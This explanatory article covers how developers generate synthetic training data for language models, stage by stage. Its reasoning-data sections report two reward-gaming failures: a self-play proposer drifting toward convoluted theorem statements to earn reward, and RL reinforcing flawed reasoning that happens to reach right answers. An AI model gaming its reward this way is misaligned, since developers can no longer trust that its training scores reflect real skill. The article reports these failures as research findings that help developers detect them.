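# What synthetic training data is meant to teach AI models, and how developers should disclose it

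## What synthetic data is and where it enters training

A large language model learns from training data to produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). For years, nearly all of this data was text that people had written for other purposes, such as web pages, books, code and forum posts. Developers now use existing models to write a good part of it. Synthetic data is training data whose content comes wholly or partly from a model or program, called the generator.

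The word "partly" matters in that definition because data can be a mix of real and synthetic. *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (Kapania, Ballard and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 29 AI practitioners and responsible-AI experts, describes a spectrum between the two. Several common kinds of record fall in the middle.

Some synthetic data starts from human writing. To make rewritten web text, a developer has a model restate a page that a person wrote, perhaps as questions and answers. The facts come from the page and the wording from the model, so the result counts as synthetic. Developers also have models answer prompts that people wrote. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI built a family of models and released all the data behind them. The team took about 83,000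 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and had the model DeepSeek R1 write new answers.

Sometimes a model writes several answers and people rank them. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which scores developers on what they disclose, counts such data as both human-annotated and model-generated in the criteria printed in its *IBM Transparency Report*. Kapania and colleagues extend the term "synthetic data" to the scores that one model gives another's output. Several of their interviewees had not thought of those scores as data at all.

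Reinforcement learning (RL) is the hardest case. The developer stores a task and a way of checking the answer, and the model writes its own responses during training. Those responses need not appear in any dataset, so an outsider reading a list of datasets may see only the tasks. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) estimates that generating the responses took 87% of the energy spent on post-training specific to Olmo 3's larger reasoning model.

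### The stages of training

Developers build a model in stages, and a synthetic record looks different at each. One invented problem can illustrate every stage. A tank holds 180 litres, a hose adds 12 litres a minute, and a leak drains 3. The question is how long the tank takes to fill, and the answer is 20 minutes.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. The model predicts the next token across a varied body of text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3. A synthetic record at this stage is a document, such as a web page about garden water tanks rewritten as a list of common questions with answers, one of which explains why a slow leak makes a tank take longer to fill.

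Mid-training comes next and uses less text, chosen more deliberately. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training. The data is usually more specialised (code, mathematics, text in the form of instructions), with some general text mixed in. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens, about 57.5 billion of them from sources that its developers label synthetic. A record might be the tank problem with a worked solution: the net rate is 12 − 3 = 9 litres a minute, and 180 ÷ 9 = 20 minutes.

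Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses to example prompts. It is the first of the post-training stages, which turn a text predictor into an assistant. The smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model was trained on about 2.27 million such examples. For example, a prompt might pose the tank problem and ask for a one-sentence answer, with the response "It takes 20 minutes, because the leak cuts the filling rate to 9 litres a minute."

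Preference training uses two responses to the same prompt and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The tank record would hold the response above, marked as chosen, and a rejected one that ignores the leak and answers 15 minutes. People don't have to do the marking. For the Olmo 3 reasoning models, Ettinger and colleagues took chosen responses from a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and rejected ones from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion, assuming the larger model would do better. The effect of the chosen responses depended on the training stage. Further SFT on them alone lowered a development model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while preference training on the pairs raised it to 72.9.

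In RL the model writes its own responses, and training adjusts it towards those that score higher. The stored record contains only the tank problem and the number 20. Olmo 3's reasoning models used about 105,000 prompts at this stage.

The boundaries between these stages are conventions. *It's All Training* (2026), from the company Pleias, describes models trained in a single stage on SYNTH, a synthetic corpus of almost 80 billion tokens built from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. The corpus includes instructions, reasoning and answers drawn from supplied passages, so the models see all of these from the start, and no SFT or RL follows. The models are small, the largest using about a billion parameters at a time, so the result is weak evidence of whether a leading developer could do the same. But it does mean that a stage's name is a poor guide to the purpose of its data.

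### Synthetic text in pretraining

Pretraining has no single target behaviour, so it is harder to see what synthetic text should add. The two main methods are rephrasing, which keeps the content of an existing document but changes its form, and textbook-style generation, in which a model writes new teaching material from a topic or a few keywords.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared rephrasing methods in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, generating over a trillion tokens. In their standard test, they trained a model of 1.2 billion parameters on about 21 billion tokens, half rephrased and half original web text, and averaged its scores over 12 benchmarks. The best ordinary web corpus they tried, DCLM, scored 13.77. Rewriting pages as mathematics problems with solutions gave 15.31, tables 14.83, question lists 14.45 and tutorials 14.30. Plain paraphrase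 in the style of Wikipedia gave 13.14, below DCLM but above the 11.82 for the unrewritten source pages, which came from another web corpus, FineWeb.

Using a larger generator did not help much. With the mathematics prompt, a generator with 1 billion parameters produced better training data than one with 27 billion. Variety seems to matter more than following instructions. One generator followed the required format every time but began 115 of 1,000 outputs with identical text, and it produced worse training data than another generator that gave a complete solution only 68% of the time.

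Part of the gain may come from making the training text look like the tests rather than from a real improvement, as Niklaus and colleagues note. Their table format added 18.72 points on a reading-comprehension benchmark but lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. In all four new formats, training on rephrased text alone did worse than training on a mix of rephrased and web text.

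*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of test formats by measuring how well a model predicts held-out text. Across more than 1,000 trained models, a mix of one-third rephrased and two-thirds web text reached the same prediction error five to ten times faster than web text alone, at larger data budgets. Rephrased text by itself was no faster than web text, and textbook-style text by itself was notably worse. Both studies find that mixing helps, but Kang and colleagues arrive at about 30% synthetic text and Niklaus and colleagues at 60–80%. The different measures may explain some of this gap, since rephrased text resembles a benchmark more than it resembles ordinary prose.

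Rankings of whole corpora are even less reliable. *It's All Training* reports that SYNTH beat two web-derived corpora by 16–17 points on multiple-choice tests. Niklaus and colleagues scored an earlier release of SYNTH at 10.03, well below a third corpus, DCLM.

### The loop from specification to evaluation

The work usually follows the same loop at every stage. A developer writes a specification of the wanted behaviour, collects or generates prompts, generates responses, checks them, filters the set, trains a model on what remains and evaluates the result. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book-length survey, adds that the trained model can generate data for the next round.

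The Python data for Olmo 3's reasoning models illustrates each step. The team wanted correct programs preceded by visible reasoning. It gathered prompts from four existing collections and had QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, write up to 16 responses to each. It kept only the responses that passed test cases written by a different model, GPT-4.1. The team then applied the filters it used for all the SFT data, removing examples with incomplete reasoning, unclear licences, heavy repetition or mentions of other developers. Finally, it removed examples that overlapped with the evaluation sets.

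In a small trial, replacing the existing code data with this set raised the score on one Python benchmark from 34.7 to 37.8 but lowered the score on another from 35.4 to 30.5. The team kept at least part of every set it tested, because each generally helped on some evaluation.

The checking step depends on whether a right answer exists. Where one does, developers use a verifier, a program or rule that decides whether a response is correct. Olmo 3's mathematics verifier compares the response with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0, its code verifier runs tests, and its instruction verifier checks each stated constraint. No such program exists for open-ended conversation, so developers use a model judge, a language model that grades responses. Olmo 3's judge gives a score between 0 and 1, sometimes using a reference answer. A judge can be biased. One practitioner told Kapania and colleagues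 that GPT-4 would probably favour GPT-4's text when scoring.

Rejection sampling means generating several responses to a prompt and keeping only those that pass a check. If a model attempts the tank problem eight times and five attempts give the correct answer, 20, those five go into the training set. This check tests only the final answer, so an attempt that reached 20 through two errors that cancelled out would also be kept.

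Distillation is training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. If the developer can see the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token, training can minimise

L(θ) = E[ Σₜ D( q(· | x before t) ‖ p_θ(· | x before t) ) ]

Here x is a piece of text, q is the teacher's distribution over the token at position t, p_θ is the student's, and D measures how far apart the two are. The sum runs over all positions, and E averages over texts. Often the developer has only the teacher's written output, so q puts all its weight on the token the teacher wrote, and the formula reduces to ordinary SFT on the teacher's text. In an on-policy version, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token, so the student gets corrections on its own mistakes.

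The practitioners interviewed in mid-2024 for the Kapania study mostly validated synthetic data by "eyeballing" samples rather than with formal checks. One said there was no appetite for more validation because of deadlines.

### Source, method, purpose and effect

Public statements about synthetic data tend to conflate four facts. The source is whatever generated the data. The method is how the developer used that generator, including the prompts and checks. The purpose is the behaviour or use the data is meant to teach, and the effect is what the trained model actually learned.

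Olmo 3's documentation makes it possible to distinguish the source, method, purpose and effect of one mid-training set. Qwen2.5 32B Instruct wrote questions and answers based on Wikipedia passages, under a range of constraints. The set was meant to improve reading comprehension. In a trial against web text alone, it produced a gain of nearly 2 points on a group of question-answering tests, concentrated in the reading-comprehension ones.

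None of the four can substitute for another. The same generator can write both refusals and algebra, and rejection sampling works for both. A dataset can also have effects beyond its purpose. When Ettinger and colleagues added a set aimed at following precise instructions to a small trial mix, the score on an instruction-following benchmark rose from 35.7 to 70.4, as intended, but a general-knowledge score also rose, from 52.4 to 64.1, and a coding score fell from 35.4 to 25.0. A developer can state a purpose before training starts but needs an experiment to establish an effect.

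### Why developers generate data

Developers' use of synthetic data is usually explained by a looming shortage of human text, and *Agentic Large Language Models* reproduces a projection in which training sets use up the public stock around 2028. For data meant to teach a behaviour, the lack of suitable examples is a more pressing problem. People seldom write down every step of their thinking, and the web holds few records of an assistant working through a task with a calendar, an inbox and a database over several days. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), the technical report on a model meant to run on a user's own device, describes generating tool-use examples because real data is difficult to collect at scale. The pipeline generates fictional users, then tasks for them, then rubrics for judging the results.

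Developers also use synthetic data to save money and expert time. One practitioner in the Kapania study could get expert-level mathematics and science examples without recruiting mathematicians or scientists. Another compared automated attacks on a model with manual ones, which might take a security expert 45 minutes per sample. Even when each record takes little money or labor to produce, the total emissions can be large. Morrison and colleagues estimate that generating data for Olmo 3 emitted 675 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, slightly more than the 647 tonnes from the final training runs.

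Developers also want control over difficulty and coverage. *Autodata* (2026) describes a system in which one model writes a task, a weak solver and a strong solver both attempt it, and a judge assesses the results. The goal is to produce tasks that the weak solver usually fails and the strong solver usually completes, because the weak solver can learn from them. For coverage, SYNTH varies each question along six axes, including question type, complexity and the kind of user asking.

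Developers have limited control over what a generator produces. A practitioner in the Kapania study wanted prompts reflecting many social and cultural identities, but every response was about tacos. One example mentioning Mexican food had ended up in the generator's instructions and overridden the rest.

### The five purposes

Developers generate data for many ends, but five account for much of the work on assistants:

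- Reasoning: working through a problem in steps to a correct answer.
- Instruction following: doing what the prompt asks, including its limits on form and length.
- Harmlessness: declining or safely handling requests and situations that would lead to harm, without refusing acceptable ones.
- Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG): answering from documents fetched and placed in the model's input at the time of use.
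- Tool use: calling external software, such as a search engine or a code runner, and acting on what it returns.

Reasoning, instruction following and harmlessness are general behaviours, wanted in almost any conversation, while RAG and tool use are particular ways of using a model. IBM makes the same distinction in its entry for the Stanford index. The distinction affects how a developer writes the data, because a RAG record must include documents and a tool-use record must include tools, but a harmlessness record can be just a question and a reply.

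One record can serve several purposes. Suppose the tank problem comes with the pump's manual, which is the only source for the flow rate, and the user wants a one-line answer. A good response has to find the flow rate, do the arithmetic and fit on one line, so the record belongs under RAG, reasoning and instruction following. SYNTH combines purposes like this on a large scale. A fifth of its factual questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge, and the same stream of questions appears again with up to ten retrieved passages attached. A developer who reported how many records served each purpose would count many of them more than once.

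## Generating data to teach reasoning

Data generated to teach reasoning is easier to check than data generated for the other four purposes, because a verifier can often determine whether an answer is right. Researchers call the written steps before the answer a chain of thought or a reasoning trace.

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Collect problems whose answers a program can check.
2. Have a model write several worked solutions to each problem.
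3. Throw out the solutions that end in a wrong answer.
4. Estimate how hard each problem is, often from its pass rate (the share of attempts that succeed), and drop problems that are too easy or out of reach.
5. Train on what remains, using the solutions for SFT or only the problems and answers for RL.

Developers use variants of this procedure for reasoning about safety rules and for multi-step tasks with tools, where a check is harder to write.

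### STaR and its loop

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used this procedure when models could barely do arithmetic. The researchers started with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and large sets of questions with answers but no reasoning. They put about ten worked examples in the prompt and had the model attempt every question. They kept the attempts that reached the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and used the improved model to attempt the questions again. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the resulting model scored 72.5%. That was 12.5 points better than GPT-J trained to give answers directly, and about level with a model 30 times larger (73.0%).

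This loop is a close relative of RL. Suppose the model M writes reasoning r̂ and answer ŷ for a problem x whose right answer is y. RL would maximise the expected number of correct answers, and the gradient of that quantity is

∇J = Σ E[ 1(ŷ = y) · ∇ log p_M(ŷ, r̂ | x) ]

The term 1(ŷ = y) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Wrong attempts therefore contribute nothing, just as if a developer had deleted them from an SFT dataset.

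The loop makes no progress on problems that the model never solves. For these, Zelikman and colleagues showed the model the right answer, asked for reasoning that led to it, and removed the hint from the training record. They called this rationalisation, and it sped up learning on their arithmetic task. With a strong modern model, it seems to do harm. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) holds the generator, problems and correctness filter fixed and varies only whether the generator is shown the answer and asked to reach it. Training a reasoning model on its own answer-conditioned solutions sharply lowered its accuracy. The solutions all passed the filter, but they argued backwards from the answer, often stating it early. The harm came from the instruction to reach the answer, not from seeing the answer. GPT-J, the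 model that Zelikman and colleagues used, probably avoided this harm because it did not already reason well.

### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a much larger pipeline, which began without any worked solutions. The team ran RL directly on a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, using rule-based rewards for correct answers and for format. The model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, produced reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

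The team then used R1-Zero to generate several solutions to each of thousands of problems, and kept those that were correct and readable. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote them in a more conversational style, and people checked the results. SFT on this small set, followed by more RL, produced the model that wrote the main dataset.

For the main dataset, the team sampled multiple responses to each reasoning prompt and kept only the correct ones. When rules couldn't check an answer, the team used DeepSeek-V3 to compare it with a reference answer. The team also filtered out reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks. This left about 600,000 reasoning samples. The team then added about 200,000 samples for other tasks, such as writing, factual questions and translation, some of them reused from DeepSeek-V3's supervised fine-tuning data.

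The exact total was 804,745 records: 395,285 in mathematics, 211,129 in code, 10,124 in science, 10,395 in logic and 177,812 in general use. A developer could honestly report the general records as 22% of the set by count or about 6% by tokens. The shares differ because a mathematics record averages about 6,100 tokens and a general one about 1,400.

DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller open models on these samples, using SFT alone. To find out whether a small model could do as well without a teacher, the team also ran RL directly on Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, for more than 10,000 steps. The scores are percentages:

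| Training of the 32B model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 (contest mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL directly | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| SFT on DeepSeek-R1 data | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

Distillation did better on every test. The comparison leaves out the cost of the teacher, which is about twenty times the student's size, so distillation mainly helps developers who already have access to one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) offers an explanation. A weaker model more often reaches right answers through bad reasoning, which RL can reinforce, whereas distillation supplies sound reasoning from the start.

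### Selecting problems by pass rate

If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one correct solution in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.2, the chance in eight attempts is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. Rejection sampling can therefore collect solutions to problems that the model usually gets wrong.

It also tilts the dataset towards easy problems. If a model attempts each problem eight times, a problem with a pass rate of 0.95 yields an average of 7.6 correct solutions, while one with a pass rate of 0.2 yields 1.6. Unless the developer caps the number of solutions per problem, the easier problem gets almost five times as many records.

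In RL, the pass rate determines whether a task teaches anything at all. DeepSeek used a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares a group of responses to the same problem. Response i has reward rᵢ, and its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model attempts the tank problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight responses are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the task provides no training signal.

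A question provides no training signal when all the sampled responses succeed or all fail. For n responses and a pass rate of p, the probability of this is pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ. With eight responses, it is 66% at a pass rate of 0.95, under 1% at 0.5, and 92% at 0.01. DeepSeek sampled 16 responses per question, which lowers the probability at a pass rate of 0.95 to 44% but doubles the computation needed to generate the responses.

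A task's pass rate depends on the model and changes as the model trains. A task that was informative in the first week of training may be useless in the third, so a developer who filters tasks only once, before training, will end up with many useless ones.

### Which choices in the data matter

DeepSeek's report doesn't isolate the effect of each choice in its pipeline. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) isolated the effects of such choices in *OpenThoughts*, with more than 1,000 controlled experiments. In each, they generated 31,600 examples with one variant of their own pipeline, fine-tuned the same model (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) on them, and averaged its scores on eight tests of mathematics, code and science.

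The source of the questions had a large effect on scores, with the best and worst of 27 sources of coding questions differing by 17.2 points on average. Whether a person or a model had written the questions mattered much less. Training on the best model-written mathematics source gave a score of 58.8 on the mathematics tests, compared with 58.5 for the best human-written one. Mixing in more sources lowered scores, from an average of 41.3 with the best two coding sources to 36.4 with the best sixteen.

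The number of answers per question made little difference at a fixed dataset size. In the science trials without duplicate questions, one answer each to 31,600 questions gave an average of 35.0, and sixteen answers each to about 2,000 questions gave 36.2. A developer who has run out of good questions can therefore still make the dataset sixteen times larger by using sixteen answers for each one.

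The most surprising result was that QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, even though DeepSeek-R1 is the better reasoner on several tests. DeepSeek-R1 beats QwQ-32B by 23 points on JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering entrance questions. Yet training on mathematics data from QwQ-32B gave an average score of 44.2, against 41.6 for data from DeepSeek-R1. Developers therefore can't choose a teacher by its leaderboard rank and have to test it by training a model on its output.

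Guha and colleagues scaled the best variant up to 1.2 million examples. The resulting model scored 53.3% on AIME 2025, which they had kept out of all earlier experiments. DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size scored 38.0%.

A much smaller dataset can also improve reasoning substantially. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected about 59,000 questions and had a Gemini model write a reasoning trace for each. They removed badly formatted items and every question that either of two Qwen models could already solve, then sampled across 50 subject areas, favouring long traces. SFT on the final 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 processors and raised a 32-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score from 26.7% to 50.0%. Training on a random 1,000 examples from the cleaned pool gave 36.7%, and training on the whole pool gave 53.3%.

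A thousand carefully selected examples give a developer much of the gain, but larger sets still seem to add more. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, and the 95% interval puts the full pool anywhere from 13 points worse to 20 points better than the selected thousand. DeepSeek's distilled 32B model, trained on 800 times as many examples from a different teacher, reached 72.6%.

### Whether the solutions need to be right

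There is only weak evidence that discarding wrong solutions, the third step of the procedure, helps with SFT. Guha and colleagues generated twice as many mathematics answers as they needed and compared ways of choosing half. Having a GPT model verify the answers gave an average score of 40.0, and choosing at random gave 41.6. The s1 team graded the solutions in its thousand examples and found that only 53.6% were correct.

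More recent work removes the correct solutions. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) compares models trained only on correct traces with models trained only on incorrect ones, and finds that the incorrect traces still produce most of the gain. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) reports much the same result with just 50 examples of each kind. Its explanation is that models learn from the sound intermediate steps that often precede a wrong answer.

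The benefit of training only on correct solutions seems to depend partly on how hard the tasks are. In *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), correct-only data and data that mixed correct and incorrect solutions gave almost identical scores on AIME 2025 (32.29% and 32.50%). For easy tasks, correct-only data was better by 4.78 points on AIME 2024, while for hard tasks, mixed data was better by 1.66 points. This may be because filtering hard problems discards most of the attempts, including a lot of useful work.

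So a correctness filter may be unnecessary for SFT, and the harm from answer-conditioned solutions shows that it isn't sufficient either. Neither conclusion applies to RL, where the check on the final answer supplies nearly all of the training signal.

### Problems written by models

RL needs a steady supply of tasks at the right difficulty, but a fixed collection of human-written problems eventually becomes too easy. One way to generate new tasks is self-play, in which a proposer model writes problems and a solver model attempts them.

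The proposer's problems need reliable answers, and the neatest methods get them from something other than a language model. In *Survive or Collapse* (2026), the proposer writes a program and an input, and the solver must predict the output. Running the program gives the correct answer. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), the proposer writes an optimisation problem in words, along with its mathematical form and working code. The solver sees only the words and has to reconstruct the mathematical form and the code.

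The problems also have to be worth solving. The standard approach rewards the proposer for tasks that are neither trivial nor effectively unsolvable, a property that *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), an overview of the area, calls learnability. But a proposer can make a problem hard just by making it convoluted, without making it worth solving.

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, give the most convincing demonstration of this failure and of a remedy. They worked in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every step of a proof, so a lucky guess earns nothing. Their targets were 3,323 theorems. For each unsolved theorem, the proposer wrote a related but simpler one, and the solver made eight attempts at both. With a solve rate of s on the new theorem, the proposer's reward was

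R = (1 − s) × G

and it was zero if the solver never succeeded or if the theorem was among the easiest 30% of the batch. G is a score from a third model, the guide, for how relevant and how cleanly stated the new theorem is. All three models started from the same 7-billion-parameter prover.

Without the guide, the proposer drifted towards long statements joined by "or", which rose to over 80% of its output and did not help the solver with the targets. With the guide, such statements stayed near their natural frequency. The eventual solve rate, estimated from curves fitted to the results, was 7% above that of the best ordinary RL method, well outside the fit's 1.1% uncertainty.

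After 200 rounds, the small prover had also solved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model solves in four attempts at each. This comparison favors the small model, which had made 1,600 attempts at each theorem by then. The advantage over ordinary RL on the same theorems is better evidence that the generated problems helped.

A problem can be relevant and well stated without teaching the solver anything it needs. *CompassPlay* (2026) therefore scores each proposed task by its gradient, the direction in which training on the task would move the solver's parameters. The proposer gets a higher reward when this direction matches the one produced by a reference set of target problems. The method estimates a task's value without a separate training run, but developers must already have problems that represent the skill they want to teach.

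### How reasoning data fails

A right answer can come from wrong reasoning. The risk is greatest with multiple-choice questions, and DeepSeek's RL data included 22,000 of them. A model that guesses at random among four options has a 90% chance of getting at least one right answer in eight attempts. *FAPO* (2025) found that flawed solutions with right answers persist throughout RL. They speed up progress early on, when the model can't yet produce anything better, but may slow it later.

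*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) proposes two tests to reveal the problem, which accuracy alone won't show. One cuts the reasoning short and measures whether the model's answer changes. The other gives the reasoning to a second model and checks whether that reasoning points clearly to a single answer. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports a related problem, overconfidence, and finds that STaR-style training often worsens the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

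Faulty answer keys are harmful mainly in RL. If the stored answer to the tank problem were 15 minutes instead of 20, training would reward the responses that ignore the leak. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes wrong reference answers from errors in the program that compares answers, either of which corrupts the reward. Its experiments include a second check that supposedly wrong labels are actually wrong. Without that check, some "noisy" data contains correct answers, which makes RL look more robust to wrong answers than it is.

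Wrong answer keys can be common. Bailey and colleagues began with 5,000 theorems that software had translated into Lean, and removed a third of them because GPT-5 mini judged that translation errors had made them impossible to prove. Selecting for difficulty raises the share of wrong keys, because a problem with a wrong key has a pass rate near zero and so looks very hard. A key may be wrong if several strong models agree on a different answer.

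Training problems that are too close to benchmark items inflate scores. The overlap can enter in pretraining, before the developer generates any data. Several studies had reported that even random or incorrect rewards improved Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500 and AIME, but rarely helped Llama models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) traced this to benchmark problems in Qwen2.5's pretraining data and proposed testing on freshly generated arithmetic. OpenThoughts and s1 both use Qwen2.5 models. The contamination affects their absolute scores more than their comparisons between datasets, because every model in a comparison starts with the same contamination.

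A model that has memorized its training problems usually scores lower on problems published after training. DeepSeek-R1's drop was fairly small, from 79.8% on AIME 2024 to 75% on AIME 2025.

A model can learn to write at length without reasoning any better. In DeepSeek's early RL experiments with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, responses grew longer and more repetitive, but AIME scores did not improve meaningfully. A developer can detect this by plotting response length against accuracy on held-out problems. Length seems to be a better guide to the difficulty of a question than to the quality of a solution. Guha and colleagues got their best mathematics and science data by choosing questions that drew long responses. But when Muennighoff and colleagues resampled their trained model until its reasoning traces fitted a length limit, accuracy fell as the limit rose, perhaps because long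 traces often come from a model that has made a mistake and is backtracking.

### Adding ability or drawing it out

Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at using those it gained in pretraining. Much of the argument depends on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by RL. The RL versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

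Lucky guesses could explain that result, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the base model had produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems. They concluded that RL had made existing solutions more frequent and eliminated some rarer ones. DeepSeek's account of its own base model is consistent with this conclusion. The model's pretraining text included a lot of math and code, as well as web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models, which gave RL plausible solutions to select from.

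Muennighoff and colleagues also argue that training elicits reasoning ability the model already has, but for a different reason. They suggest that 1,000 examples are too few to teach reasoning, so the ability must already have been there. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the same conclusion from their s1 result. But s1 used distillation, and Yue and colleagues found that distillation, unlike RL, extends the range of problems a model can solve. The small size of the dataset therefore doesn't settle what the model learned from it.

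The best evidence that RL can add to a model's abilities comes from tasks that combine skills. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write physics simulations. On combinations of features absent from training, its success rate rose from near zero to 60–70%, but it stayed near zero on problems that needed a qualitatively different approach. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The researchers removed every training puzzle whose solution followed a certain pattern, and the model still learned to produce that pattern. The base model could write expressions with the pattern, but very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them.

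The Lean experiments support the same conclusion. Bailey and colleagues' method proved more theorems than repeated sampling without training did, and neither method can score by guessing in Lean.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as an ability. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 1% of attempts. Its chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is 92%. If RL raises the success rate per attempt to 50%, pass@256 rises only from 92% to nearly 100%. The model has gained little by this measure, even though a user who asks once is now 50 times as likely to get a correct answer.

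Improving existing skills can also produce what looks like a new skill. If a problem has five independent steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time, it solves the whole problem once in 100,000 attempts on average. Even with 1,024 attempts, it has only about a 1% chance of solving it. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model solves the problem about 59% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes a similar argument to support the view that RL adds new abilities.

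RL needs an occasional success to learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes that the problems most in need of new reasoning produce no reward, and argues that a curriculum can overcome this obstacle. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) concludes that RL builds new strategies only when the model already has the component skills, and otherwise amplifies old ones.

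In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), RL on separate skills often improved those skills, but the gains did not reliably carry over to tasks that combined them. A developer who wants a model to combine skills should therefore generate tasks that require combining them. Most of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so they are weak evidence of how much RL adds in the largest models.

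## Generating data to teach instruction following

Instruction following covers three skills, and developers teach each with different data. A model has to respond to a request instead of just continuing the text. It has to meet explicit constraints, such as a word limit, a format or a ban on certain words. And when several parties give it conflicting instructions, it has to follow the right one. A pretrained model that receives the tank problem might continue with a second tank problem, because textbooks often print several in a row. An assistant should answer the original problem, in one sentence if the user asks for that. But if the model runs in a tutoring service whose operator allows only hints, it should give a hint instead.

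### Responding to a request at all

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, mostly responded to instructions with irrelevant and repetitive text. In *Self-Instruct* (2022), Wang, Kordi and colleagues trained it on tasks it had written itself. They started with a pool of 175 tasks written by people. At each step they showed GPT-3 eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two by the model, and had it write new ones. GPT-3 then wrote an input and an output for each. For classification tasks it chose the label first and wrote an input to match, because when it wrote the input first, it favoured one label. For example, when the task was to detect grammar errors, it usually wrote grammatical sentences. A filter removed instructions that overlapped too much with existing ones.

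The process produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. One of the researchers checked 200 examples and found that 92% had a valid instruction but only 54% were valid in every part. Training GPT-3 on the data still raised its score on 119 unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, on a scale of 0 to 100 that measures overlap with reference answers. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on private user data and human labels, scored 40.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that flawed examples helped because most were partly correct or at least in the right format.

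### Harder and more varied prompts

*WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, a method in which a model rewrites simple prompts using one of six operations, chosen at random. Five make the prompt harder: adding a constraint, deepening the question, making it more concrete, requiring more reasoning steps, or adding complicated input such as code. The sixth writes a new, rarer prompt in the same domain. A rewrite that adds a constraint can add only 10 to 20 words, because a training set full of extremely complex prompts would make the model generalise worse. A filter then removes rewrites that add no information, copy phrases from the rewriting instructions, or lead the model to give a short answer containing "sorry".

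Four rounds turned 52,000 prompts into 250,000. Human annotators preferred ChatGPT's answers to the trained model's overall (40.8% to 28.0%), but on the hardest prompts they preferred the trained model's (42.9% to 35.0%). The whole test had only 218 prompts, so the result on the hardest ones is weak evidence.

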